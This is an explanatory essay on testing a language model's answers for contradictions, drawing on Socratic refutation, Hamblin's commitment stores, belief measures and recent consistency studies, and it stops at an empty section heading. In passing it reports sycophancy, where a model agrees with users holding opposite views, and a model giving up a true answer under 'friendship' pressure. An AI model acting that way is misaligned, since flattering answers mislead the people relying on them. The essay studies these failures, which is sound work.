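# Detecting contradictions in a language model's stated premises and reasoning

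## What does it mean to catch a language model in a contradiction?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies build these programs into assistants that answer questions and give advice. A person who gets an answer can ask what it assumes, what follows from those assumptions, and whether the model accepts what follows. Sometimes the replies cannot all be true, which means the model has contradicted itself. Anyone with the transcript can show this by ordinary logic, without trusting the model's account of its own workings. Socrates questioned Athenians in a similar way, but a model produces words differently from a person, and this affects what a contradiction means.

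### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths when the network makes mistakes, and the network gradually picks up the patterns in its training data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Its basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how this produces text. Given the text so far, w₁ … wₙ, the network assigns a probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) to each possible next token. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the result.

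Engineers call this random draw sampling, and it is the simplest reason why an unchanged network can give different answers to the same question. Suppose that after the words "The best route for you is the" the network assigns "train" a probability of 70 per cent and "bus" 30 per cent. Most runs will continue with "train", but some will continue with "bus". Because every later token depends on the tokens before it, those runs will probably go on to give reasons why the bus is best.

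A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which removes most of this variation. Rewording a question still changes the probabilities, because the network receives different text. Researchers can't always set the temperature to zero. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted to do so for every model whose consistency they were testing, but the vendor's interface did not allow it for some, including the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

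The game of twenty questions shows how much a conversation with a chatbot can differ from one with a person. Shanahan and colleagues give an example in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it a series of yes/no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A human player who had picked an object at the start could not honestly do that. Unless the model had written an object down somewhere, perhaps in text hidden from the user, it had not picked one and was only giving answers that fit its earlier ones.

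Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. The model generates this text token by token, like all its output, and the final answer continues from it, so the reasoning can shape the answer. Even so, the chain of thought may not accurately describe what determined the answer.

### Stated premises, commitments and beliefs

Suppose a model recommends the train, and an examiner (the person or second model asking the questions) asks what the recommendation assumes. The model replies that the cheapest route is best for this traveller. That is a stated premise, which is a claim that a model gives, or accepts when asked, as a reason for its answer. The claim is a stated premise even if it played no part in producing the recommendation.

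When a model states a claim, it also takes on a commitment, which is a claim that a speaker has publicly asserted or conceded and not withdrawn, whether or not the speaker believes it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who in 1970 described each party to a dialogue as having a "commitment-store", a running record of what that party has publicly accepted. *A dialogue model of belief*, an article that builds on Hamblin's work, gives the example of a woman who testifies under oath that Bruce was at the bank yesterday. She is now committed to that claim, whatever she privately thinks. Hamblin preferred "accepted" to "believed" because belief is a psychological word. That makes his notion convenient for language models, since an examiner can read commitments off a transcript.

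Deciding when a program has asserted something still takes some care. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, use "endorsement" to mean that a model's output presents a claim as true, and they leave open whether anything like human intention is behind it. Under their rules, a reply counts as endorsement if it affirms a claim while disclaiming certainty, but not if it openly declines to affirm either the claim or its negation.

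Whether a model has withdrawn an earlier answer also matters. In some of their dialogues, a model rejected the statement that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, then accepted it after the examiner had set up a "friendship" with it that called for trust. If the model takes back its first answer at that point, its remaining commitments may be consistent, and the problem is that it changed its answer for a bad reason.

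Saying that a model believes a claim should mean at least that the model relies on it across many questions and tasks, which a single reply cannot show. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested for this using 500 cases from each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, working out hidden roles in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 differently framed questions about every case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From a model's replies to some of the questions, they inferred a single degree of belief between 0 and 1 for each case and used it to predict the replies they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-back replies correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for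 weaker models. Attributing beliefs to strong models is therefore useful for predicting their replies, at least when the unknown has a yes-or-no answer.

Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a network trained only to predict text have the function of predicting text, so a false representation that predicts well is not defective. On this argument, such a network has no beliefs. They argue that further training that rewards truthful answers may change the function of these states, in which case the model might well have beliefs, and the demand for consistency would apply to them. They admit that human raters reward what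 they think is true, which may not be close enough to the truth to have this effect.

They also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a proposition p. Take the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(p), and of all the ways of dissenting, ds(p). Then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If assent has a probability of 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasive replies the remaining 0.2, the strength of belief is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Because the measure relies only on the model's answers, it fails for a model that can lie, as Hofweber and colleagues say.

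### When claims cannot all be true

An inconsistent set is a group of claims that cannot all be true together, though each may be possible alone. The textbook test, in the Open Logic Project's *Other logical notions*, is whether there is any conceivable scenario in which every sentence in the group is true. The clash need not show up in any pair. Suppose a model has accepted these three claims about one traveller and one journey:

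- The cheapest route is the best route.
- The bus is the cheapest route.
- The train, and not the bus, is the best route.

Any two of these claims can be true together. Without the first claim, the traveller may care more about comfort than money. Without the second, the train could be the cheapest. Without the third, the bus is best. But all three can't be true, and an examiner who compares replies only two at a time will miss the contradiction. We can infer from logic alone that at least one claim is false, but not which one. To resolve the contradiction, the model has to withdraw or qualify at least one of them. Adding more claims can't help, because an inconsistent set stays inconsistent whatever is added to it.

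Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, have in effect built Hamblin's store as software. They give a model a file of premises and a series of related questions, and translate the premises and each answer into formal logic. After t answers the store is

Bₜ = premises ∧ answer₁ ∧ … ∧ answerₜ,

where ∧ means "and". A program called a solver checks whether everything in the store can be true at once. A contradiction appears at the step where Bₜ₋₁ could be true and Bₜ cannot. An answer of "unknown" adds nothing to the store, so a model does not contradict itself by declining to commit.

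### Five kinds of contradiction

The clashing claims can stand in different places, and the place affects how much the clash proves.

1. Within one reply: "The bus is the cheapest route, so take the train, which costs least."
2. Across turns of a conversation: the model's second answer makes the bus the cheapest route, its sixth makes it the train, and it never withdraws the second.
3. Across fresh conversations: two new sessions, in which the model cannot see its earlier answers, get the same question, and one reply is "bus" and the other "train".
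4. Between premises and conclusion: the model accepts that the cheapest route is best and that the bus is cheapest, and concludes that the train is best.
5. Between a stated principle and conduct: the model declares that nobody should recommend a route without checking the timetable, then recommends one without checking.

A contradiction within a single reply is the hardest to explain away, provided the examiner is strict about what counts. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses a suitably strict definition, in which the two passages must concern the same thing under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same way of measuring, and the reply must not withdraw either of them or offer it as a mere alternative. One of the paper's examples is a reply that identifies an artefact as a bronze *zun* but gives "bronze *ding*", a different type of Chinese vessel, as its final answer. The definition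 covers the delivered answer, so a chain of thought that tries an idea and drops it doesn't count as a contradiction.

A contradiction across turns often depends on an unstated fact. Luo and colleagues give the example of a guessing game in which the model denies that its secret animal has any white parts, then contradicts itself when the guesser asks directly whether the animal is an Arctic bear. The answers conflict only if Arctic bears are white, so a careful examiner would get the model to accept that claim as well.

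Sampling causes the most trouble when comparing fresh conversations. If the model above, with a strength of belief of 0.75, answers yes or no by sampling at probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, two fresh conversations will disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5 per cent. Neither conversation contains a contradiction, and it is not obvious that a single speaker has contradicted itself. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred beliefs shift as it reasons, so it can be useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running instance from those of the underlying model.

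Disagreement between a model's replies matters to people who rely on it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures are hard or impossible to detect until someone compares replies. Their leading example is sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the questioner without being given a better reason. Each reply can look sensible on its own, but the fault appears when two users with opposite opinions ask the same question and the model agrees with both.

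Conflicts between principle and conduct need separate treatment, because breaking one's own rule is not a contradiction in the logician's sense. Hodges (1980) observes in *Logic* that a woman who slaps her children for lying and then lies herself may be two-faced, but she need not be illogical. "Lying is wrong" and "she lied" can both be true. The statements become inconsistent only if the speaker also accepts that the lie was permissible. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which a model described equitable distribution as a strict moral duty in one reply and treated a policy opposed to it as permissible in another. Ordinary logic can deal with this case because the conflict is between two stated commitments.

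### Why the test does not need introspection

After a model gives a strange answer, an obvious question to ask it is "Why did you say that?" Its answer is a self-report, which is only as reliable as the model's access to its own internal processes. A self-report counts as introspection if it depends on the internal state it describes, and not only on what an outsider could infer.

Researchers disagree about how demanding the definition of introspection should be. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires an accurate report that is causally linked to the internal state it describes. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), critics reply that a model could meet this definition by reading its own transcript, which another model or a human could do equally well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection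 in AI* (2025) therefore requires a model to report its own state better than another model with the same external information could. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds that the report must come from an internal representation of the state itself. The evidence that models meet such standards is mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Comparing commitments avoids the dispute. The examiner asks:

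- Do you accept P?
- Does P imply Q?
- Do you accept Q?

If a model says yes to P, yes to whether Q follows from P, and no to Q, its answers are inconsistent, whatever produced them. An examiner can establish this just by reading the transcript, although a model's self-report based on such a reading would not count as introspection. The middle question is needed when the step from P to Q depends on a fact or an interpretation that the model could reject. When Q follows from P by logic alone, accepting P and denying Q is already inconsistent, and answering no to the middle question only adds a mistake about logic.

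Pres and colleagues similarly distinguish consistency among ordinary answers that don't refer to one another from consistency between a model's description of its behaviour and the behaviour itself. "Why did you say that?" calls for a description of the model's own behaviour, whereas the three questions about P and Q are only about the subject under discussion.

This independence limits the result to the answers themselves. Anyone who wants to conclude more from a contradiction has to settle several questions, including whether the answers still contradict each other once the examiner has checked that the words keep their meaning and that the model has withdrawn nothing. Another is whether the contradiction existed before the questioning. Each question the examiner asks becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it may lead the model to make a commitment it would not otherwise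 have made.

The last question is what inside the model explains the contradiction, and even a transcript without contradictions is little evidence about that. Luo and colleagues had models secretly choose one of ten candidates and answer yes/no questions about it. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which candidate it had chosen. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a second model acting as judge found no contradictions in the public answers, yet the choice named in the copies changed at least once in every dialogue. The answers in the copies are also outputs of the model, so they show that it does not stick to one choice when asked, but not what the network was keeping track of while it played.

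## What does a Socratic refutation prove, and does it carry over to a model?

In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates questions people with a reputation for wisdom, gets them to agree to further claims, and derives from those a conclusion that conflicts with their original claim. Scholars call this procedure the elenchus, from a Greek word that often means refutation. An examiner uses a short version of it when asking a model whether it accepts P, whether Q follows from P, and whether it accepts Q. Scholars have argued for decades about what the elenchus proves, and most of that argument also applies to a contradiction in a model's answers.

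### How Socrates refutes Laches

Plato's *Laches* is a conversation about courage. Laches, an Athenian general, proposes that courage is endurance of the soul. Under questioning he accepts two further claims, which leaves him with three:

- T: Courage is endurance of the soul.
- q: Courage is always a fine thing.
- r: Foolish endurance is harmful, so it is not a fine thing.

T implies that foolish endurance is a kind of courage. T and q together imply that it is a fine thing, which contradicts r. Laches responds by changing T so that courage is wise endurance.

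Socrates then asks about people who dive into wells. Laches thinks that someone who holds out in a dive without the skill for it is braver than an expert, and he agrees that the unskilled diver is also more foolish. He now counts foolish endurance as courage, though he has just said that courage is wise endurance. This annoys him, and he protests that he knows what courage is but can't put it into words.

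Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, finds the same form in many of the dialogues. Socrates asks a question, often "What is X?", and the answer is the thesis T. He then collects further answers, say q, r and s, and shows that together they entail that T is false. Writing ¬ for "not", the conclusion that logic allows is

¬(T ∧ q ∧ r ∧ s),

or in words, the four claims are not all true. Nothing in the formula singles out T. Laches could have kept "wise endurance" and changed his mind about the divers, on the ground that the unskilled one is reckless and not brave at all. A model that recommends the train, after accepting that the cheapest route is best and that the bus is cheapest, has the same choice.

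### Why should the thesis be the one to go?

Socrates still often treats T as the false claim, and in the *Gorgias* he says he has proved his own opposing view true. Gregory Vlastos, a historian of ancient philosophy, asked in a 1983 article what entitles him to do this, since the other person has merely agreed to the premises q and r and Socrates has not argued for them. Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus", and *Socratic Philosophizing*, a survey of the literature, traces the dispute that followed.

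Vlastos's own solution was that Socrates relied on two assumptions that his experience of arguing with people seemed to confirm:

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- (B) Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.

(A) and (B) together imply (C), that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true. If one were false, then by (A) he would also have true beliefs that entail its negation, so his beliefs would be inconsistent, which (B) rules out. Since Socrates also believes q and r, they must be true, and T must be false. If the other person tried to save T by dropping q, then by (A) some other true belief of his would still conflict with T.

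This is a lot to assume. Richard Kraut replied in the same year that Socrates could not seriously expect to find a new argument every time someone withdrew a premise. Kraut also takes Socrates' confessions of perplexity about moral questions as sincere, which counts against (B). His more fundamental objection was that there was no problem to solve, because every argument starts from premises it doesn't argue for, and it can still be a proof if those premises are plausible enough. Vlastos conceded that there was no evidence for (A) outside the *Gorgias*. He now said that in the earlier dialogues Socrates picks premises so reasonable, and so entrenched in the other person's thinking, that there is no serious risk of the person giving them up to save the thesis.

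Kraut's answer is the most useful one for someone examining a model, because it can be made exact. If T, q and r are inconsistent, T can be true only if q or r is false, so

P(T) ≤ P(¬q) + P(¬r),

where P is how probable the examiner thinks each claim is. Suppose the examiner has looked up the fares and is 95 per cent sure that the bus is cheapest, and knows the traveller well enough to be 90 per cent sure that the cheapest route is best. The recommendation to take the train then has at most a 15 per cent chance of being right. If the examiner is only 50 per cent sure about what the traveller wants, the limit rises to 55 per cent, and the contradiction says very little about the train. The figures have to come from outside the transcript. The model's agreement to q and r is weak support for them, since the same model also asserted T.

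Benson thinks that Socrates never claimed to refute T. On Benson's reading, Socrates requires only that the other person believe the premises. Before using the claim about the well-divers, for instance, he asks only whether Laches thinks it is true. But Laches is supposed to believe T as well, so Socrates has no reason to trust the premises more than T. He can conclude only that Laches' beliefs about courage are inconsistent. Because he also holds that a person who knows a subject has consistent beliefs about it, he can add that Laches lacks the knowledge he seemed to have.

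O'Connor reports in his review of the 2002 collection *Does Socrates Have a Method?* that all twelve essays conclude he does not. Some of them find that Socrates' refutations vary too much in their aims for one theory to cover. Vlastos and Benson may therefore each be right about some of the dialogues.

Benson's conclusion is safe to draw about a model. If a model's answers about courage, or about bus fares, can't all be true, it is not a reliable authority on that group of questions, and the examiner can conclude this without deciding which answer is wrong. To conclude that T in particular is false, the examiner needs independent evidence for the premises. Vlastos's solution can't replace that evidence, because it works only if the questioner's own beliefs on the subject are all true, which the examiner would have to show first.

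### Can removing contradictions lead to the truth?

The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, agrees that the elenchus, taken as logic, only shows that some claims are inconsistent. He also points out that resolving an inconsistency can make things worse. Some of our beliefs are almost certainly false, but we don't know which, so we may drop a true one and keep the false one. Laches could have done this by dropping a true belief about divers to protect a bad definition.

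Davidson thinks that Plato, late in his career, returned to something like the elenchus (Socratic refutation) to reach the truth through consistency. This also requires Davidson's premise that "there is enough truth in everyone" to give us hope of learning what the good life is (quoted in Gjesdal 2014, *Davidson and Gadamer on Plato's Dialectical Ethics*).

Davidson argued elsewhere, most famously in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), that most of anyone's beliefs are true. He reasoned that to work out what a stranger's words mean, an interpreter has to connect them with the things that usually prompt the stranger to say them, such as rain or rabbits. This only works if the stranger is right about such things most of the time. If someone seemed wrong about nearly everything, the interpreter would have no grounds for saying what that person's beliefs were about.

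If he is right, contradictions can help identify which belief is false. Every inconsistent set contains at least one false claim, so if Laches has exactly one false belief about courage, that belief must be in every inconsistent set Socrates finds among his beliefs on the subject. Suppose T is inconsistent with q and r taken together, and also with two different beliefs, u and v, taken together. Only T is in both sets, so T is the false one. This reasoning can fail if Laches has several false beliefs. A group of false beliefs that support one another may repeatedly conflict with a single true one, and the obvious repair would be to drop the true one.

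The dissertation *Socratic Elenchus and the Coherence Theory of Truth* goes further than Davidson, arguing that the problem of the elenchus has no solution unless consistency is sufficient for truth. It is sufficient on the coherence theory of truth in its boldest form, where every belief in a consistent set is true. This solution would be hard to accept, because one person may consistently believe that the bus is cheapest and another that the train is, but only one fare is the lowest.

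Davidson's premise is much harder to defend for a model than for a person. His argument relies on things in the world, such as rain and rabbits, causing people's beliefs about them, but a model trained only on text learns from sentences about those things. Hofweber and colleagues draw a related contrast between the world people learn from, which contains no contradictions even when the evidence about it is mixed, and the text models learn from, which contains many. They trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text so that they could control how incoherent the text was. The model's internal probabilities appeared to track the degree of incoherence.

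A model may still give mostly true answers about a subject if most of what people have written about it is true, as is probably the case for the capitals of Europe. This is less likely where a popular mistake appears in print more often than its correction. The model may then give many related answers that agree with the mistake, and someone who asked it to resolve its contradictions could end up removing the correction. Training that rewards truthful answers should help, as should connecting a model to cameras or other instruments. But to find out whether a model contains "enough truth", an examiner has to check each subject separately, by comparing the model's answers with facts the examiner already has. Reflective equilibrium, the philosophers' term for adjusting principles and particular judgements until they agree, needs some such starting point too.

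### Say what you believe

Socrates usually insists that people answer with what they really think. In the *Republic* he tells Thrasymachus, "don't answer contrary to your real opinion", and in the *Protagoras* he gets angry when Protagoras offers to let a premise stand "if you wish". Davidson, who takes these examples from Vlastos, finds the rule surprising. A group of claims can be shown to be inconsistent whether or not anyone believes them, and knowing this can be useful before deciding what to believe.

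The rule makes sense given what Socrates is testing. Vlastos thought Socrates wanted to find out how everyone ought to live and to test whether the person answering lives that way. On Benson's account, Socrates is examining the person's claim to wisdom. Either way, it would not help Socrates to catch Laches in a contradiction between claims Laches made only for the sake of argument.

Some passages seem to break the rule. Thrasymachus asks what difference it makes whether he believes what he has just said, that injustice is a virtue, and Socrates replies that it makes none. Benson's explanation is that Socrates is about to derive the opposite, that justice is a virtue, from other things Thrasymachus knows he believes, and doesn't plan to use Thrasymachus's claim as a premise. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates tells Polus that Polus believes it is better to suffer injustice than to commit it, but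 Polus flatly denies believing this. Socrates means that the claim follows from Polus's other beliefs, whether Polus has noticed or not.

Even so, Socrates won't use such a hidden belief as a premise until he has taken the person through the derivation. In Benson's final version of the rule, the person must believe the premise and recognise that he believes it. An examiner questioning a model could sensibly do the same. If Q follows from what the model has accepted by a long chain of reasoning, the examiner should put each step to the model before recording Q as accepted.

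Sincerity is harder to carry over. In the *Charmides*, Charmides offers a third definition of temperance that he heard from someone else. He isn't sure that he believes it, or even that he understands it. Benson thinks this is good enough for Socrates, because Charmides at least thinks he believes it. A language model also learned its answers from other people, through what they wrote. But we can't assume that the model thinks it believes them, since researchers disagree about whether it thinks it believes anything.

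### Dialogue without belief

Another tradition drops the sincerity rule. In Hamblin's theory of dialogue, each speaker has a commitment-store, a record of the claims they are committed to, and rules determine how each move affects it. Making a statement adds a claim to the speaker's store, and saying "no commitment" removes one. A speaker can ask "Why S?" to demand a reason for S. If a speaker's store contains both a statement and its denial, the other party can demand that the speaker withdraw one of them. None of these rules depends on what the speaker believes, so a lawyer could follow them while defending a client they think is guilty.

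Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) by separating two kinds of commitment that Hamblin's simple store treats as one. A speaker who asserts a claim has to defend it if challenged, while one who concedes a claim only allows the other side to use it as a premise. Laches asserts that courage is endurance and concedes that courage is fine, so if Socrates asked him to argue for the second claim, he could fairly answer that Socrates had brought it up. A model that agrees to whatever the examiner suggests has made concessions, and it would be a mistake to report them as claims it volunteered.

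Walton and Krabbe also distinguish permissive dialogues, where speakers can usually retract a commitment, from rigorous ones, where they can't. The rigorous rules make it easier to hold speakers to what they said, but penalize those who honestly change their minds. Even when retraction is allowed, removing a contradiction may require withdrawing more than one claim. Suppose a model withdraws the claim that the bus is cheapest, but still accepts that the bus costs £10 and that the train, the only alternative, costs £40. The contradiction remains because those prices still imply that the bus is cheapest.

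*The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (Dutilh Novaes, 2020) explains deductive proof as a dialogue between two imaginary characters, Prover and Skeptic. Prover tries to lead from premises to a conclusion in small steps. Skeptic grants the premises, perhaps only to see where they lead, and objects to any step that has a counterexample, meaning a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If Skeptic can never find one, the argument is valid. When an examiner questions a model, the examiner plays Prover, deriving a conflict from what the model has granted, and the model plays Skeptic. The examiner should therefore ask "Does Q follow from P?" instead of announcing that it does, so that the model has a chance to produce a counterexample, such as a traveller for whom the cheapest route is not best because an employer pays the fare.

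The questioning shows that some of the speaker's public claims are inconsistent and that the speaker has to withdraw at least one of them. It doesn't show what goes on in the speaker's mind, or whether the speaker has one. This is less than Socrates wanted, but we can establish it about a model without settling whether the model has beliefs.

### Does a model have beliefs to refute?

If models do have beliefs, refuting them might still achieve some of what Socrates wanted. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a model's contradictions would then be a failure of rationality. They call a person with contradictory beliefs irrational, because rationality demands consistency from people, and a toaster arational, because that demand doesn't apply to it. In their view, a network that has only learned to predict contradictory text is also arational, but further training for truthfulness may make the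 demand apply to it.

The philosopher James Joyce's argument about degrees of belief gives a system that aims at truth a reason to be consistent. The accuracy of a set of beliefs can be measured by the Brier score, the sum of the squared distances between each strength of belief and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A lower score is better. Suppose a model has a strength of belief of 0.6 in "the bus is cheapest" and also 0.6 in "the bus is not cheapest". Whichever is true, its score is 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52. If it had given each claim 0.5, it would have scored 0.50, again whichever is true. Joyce proved that for any strengths of belief that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey those laws and are more accurate, whatever the world is like.

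A coherent model can still do worse on the same score than an incoherent one. A model that gives 0.9 to "the bus is cheapest" and 0.1 to its denial is coherent. If the train is in fact cheaper, it scores 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62, about three times as bad as the incoherent model's score.

Even when a model should be consistent, it can be hard to tell what a contradiction means. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model trained for truthfulness was first trained on contradictory text. If it contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational or correctly reproducing the text it learned from. To tell which, researchers would need to know how inconsistent the training text was, and nobody knows that for today's large models. Only experiments like those of Hofweber and colleagues, with text made for the purpose, can control for this inconsistency.

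Another approach is to ask whether models treat assertion as requiring belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves of the sentence can be true at once, so it is not a contradiction. The usual explanation is that by asserting the first half, the speaker presents herself as believing it, and the second half denies that she does.

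Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve models on such sentences. Eleven were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5. They ran each model with and without written reasoning. For each of 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", they wrote three sentences:

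- Moore's form: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- A harmless control: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- A contradiction: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

They told each model that a person called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, every model except Haiku with reasoning accepted the harmless sentence most often, Moore's form less often, and the contradiction least often, which is how people rank them too. Rewording Moore's sentence made little difference in most models, so they were not just recognising famous wording.

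The researchers then kept the sentence but made Robin a pupil who reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet before adding her own comment. Reading a line aloud isn't asserting it, so she can add that she doesn't believe it without absurdity. The models' acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points. In another case set in the same classroom, Robin says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", and the first half is not on the worksheet. Acceptance of this sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. The models seem to have responded to the difference between reading and asserting, and not just to the classroom setting.

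A second experiment looked at whether the models get these answers by thinking about what Robin believes. Zheng and colleagues described twelve situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and whether she was making an assertion. First they asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in each situation. Then they reversed the question. Given that Robin had said Moore's sentence, how likely was it that she was in each situation? A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow the rule

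L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s),

where S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in situation s is to say u, P(s) is how likely the situation is to begin with, and L(s | u) is how likely the listener thinks it is after hearing u. If a speaker in some situation would never say the sentence, S is zero, so the listener should rule that situation out.

Most of the models did not. In one situation, Robin has checked that the claim is true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite, like someone on a glass walkway who has read the safety report and still expects to fall. Most of the models judged that Robin would not say Moore's sentence there and would instead say that the claim was false. They had her assert what she believed, even against her evidence. Yet when they were given Moore's sentence, many of the same models named this as a situation she might be in. With reasoning switched on, such mismatches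 made up between 27 and 58 per cent of the cases where they were possible, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they made up between 2 and 34 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, and the models' written reasoning suggests the same. Qwen and Haiku named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning texts. When the researchers gave no context, in 70 per cent of the texts across all models, the model stated the rule about assertion and belief, or named the paradox, and rejected the sentence on that basis. None of the texts contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. The written reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their answers, so the researchers treat it as further behaviour. They tested only English sentences built from templates, and larger commercial models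 may do better.

The study is about how models judge Robin, and it leaves open whether they believe their own assertions. A model could know that sincere speakers believe what they say and still produce sentences that correspond to no belief of its own. For example, an assistant may tell a traveller that the bus is cheapest and, a few turns later, say that as an AI it has no beliefs. Together, these replies come close to Moore's sentence. A program that checks the transcript for logical contradictions won't flag them, because both can be true. On Hamblin's rules, the assistant is still committed to the claim about the bus, and the traveller can hold it to that claim.

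### What carries over to a model

The logic of the elenchus carries over to a model unchanged, as does the record of commitments, which is simple enough for software to keep. But Socrates also relied on three assumptions about people that an examiner can't make about a model.

Sincerity is one difficulty in applying Socratic refutation to a model. Socrates could appeal to a person's honesty, and could often tell from their reluctance that an answer was their real opinion. Telling a model to answer sincerely adds words to its prompt, which may change its answers. To know whether the new answers are closer to any beliefs the model has, we would need separate experiments that compare what it says with what it relies on elsewhere.

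Another is shame. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates blames his prosecution on the anger and embarrassment of the people he had exposed. Embarrassment is at least a sign that someone cared about being right. A model may reply to a refutation with "You're right, I apologise for the confusion", but we would expect those words whether or not the model had any state resembling shame. Such apologies are common in the text that models learn from, and the people who rate a model's answers during training may well prefer them.

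Socrates also hoped that people would change their minds, but they often didn't. Benson counts 21 people in the dialogues whose claim to wisdom Socrates examines. None of them turns out to be wise, and only seven come to accept that they are ignorant. Euthyphro leaves the conversation. But people's stubbornness also helped Socrates. Kraut suggests that he was confident of refuting people because their moral beliefs are fairly fixed, so he could count on them to keep accepting the premises he needed. A model may give up either its thesis or its premises for no good reason, just as one accepted Barcelona as the capital of Spain out of "friendship". If a model drops its thesis after a refutation, the examiner still has to find out whether the argument caused the change or whether the model would have yielded to any objection.

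A revision also doesn't normally outlast the conversation. Talking to a model does not usually change the strengths of the connections in its network. Developers can change them by further training or direct editing, but Hofweber and colleagues regard this as something done to the model from outside, not as the model responding to a reason. The *Laches* ends with an agreement to meet again the next morning, when Laches would presumably remember what had gone wrong with his definition of courage as endurance of the soul. A model that starts a new conversation without stored notes from the last one can give the same definition again.

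## How is a model questioned about its premises, step by step?

Suppose someone describes two options to a language model, asks which to choose, and gets the answer "option A". An examiner can find out whether that answer is consistent with the model's other answers by following these steps:

1. Record the answer as the thesis, T.
2. Ask what the answer assumes, and write each assumption as a separate sentence.
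3. Read the sentences back, and ask the model to confirm or correct each one.
4. Work out what follows from the confirmed sentences, one step at a time.
5. Ask about each consequence in neutral words, in fresh conversations.
6. Check whether all the claims the model has accepted can be true together.
7. If they can't, show the model the conflict and let it withdraw or qualify a claim.
8. Repeat the questions to find out how often the conflict appears.

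Socrates used most of these steps when he questioned Laches. Unlike Socrates, an examiner can also clear the model's memory of the exchange and ask it the same question twenty times.

### An example with two options

The model's recommendation gives the examiner a thesis:

- T: Option A is the right choice.

When the examiner asks what this assumes, the model talks about keeping risk low. The examiner puts that into one sentence, and the model confirms it:

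- q: The right choice is always the option with the lowest risk.

T and q together imply that A has the lowest risk, so B cannot have a lower risk than A. The examiner now asks about the risks without mentioning the recommendation. "B is safer, isn't it?" would invite a yes, so a better question is "Which option has the lower risk, A or B, or are they equal?" Suppose the model answers B. It has then accepted a third claim:

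- r: Option B has lower risk than option A.

T and q together imply risk(A) ≤ risk(B), but r implies risk(B) < risk(A), so the three claims can't all be true, though any two of them can be true together.

Because no pair conflicts, the examiner has to test the whole set at once. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model a whole set of statements and asks for a one-word verdict, "consistent" or "inconsistent". It also includes a baseline prompt that tells the model to start by identifying pairs that contradict each other. A model that followed the baseline prompt exactly would find nothing wrong with T, q and r.

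Each fresh conversation has to include the original description of the two options, or "option A" would mean nothing. It should leave out the recommendation, because a model that sees the recommendation may answer in whatever way supports it.

The examiner can also test whether the wording is neutral. *SWAY* (2026), a method for measuring sycophancy, adds an opinion to a question in two versions that differ only in which side they take. In one set of questions, people describe a quarrel and ask if they were in the wrong. The added sentence is "I'm certain" that the person was, or "I'm certain" that the person was not. Milder versions use "maybe" and "probably". The examiner could do the same with r. If the model says that B is safer after one version and that A is safer after the other, its answer depends on what the questioner seems to think, and the examiner shouldn't count r as its settled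 view.

The examiner gives the model a chance to retract by putting all three claims into one conversation and asking the model which it would change. The model might reply that the lowest risk is usually best, but that A's higher return makes up for a little extra risk. This replaces q with a weaker claim that is consistent with T and r. The examiner should keep both versions in the record, because the model confirmed the original. The examiner should also test the weaker claim in fresh conversations, since a model just shown a contradiction may offer an exception that it never mentions again.

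### Telling a contradiction from noise

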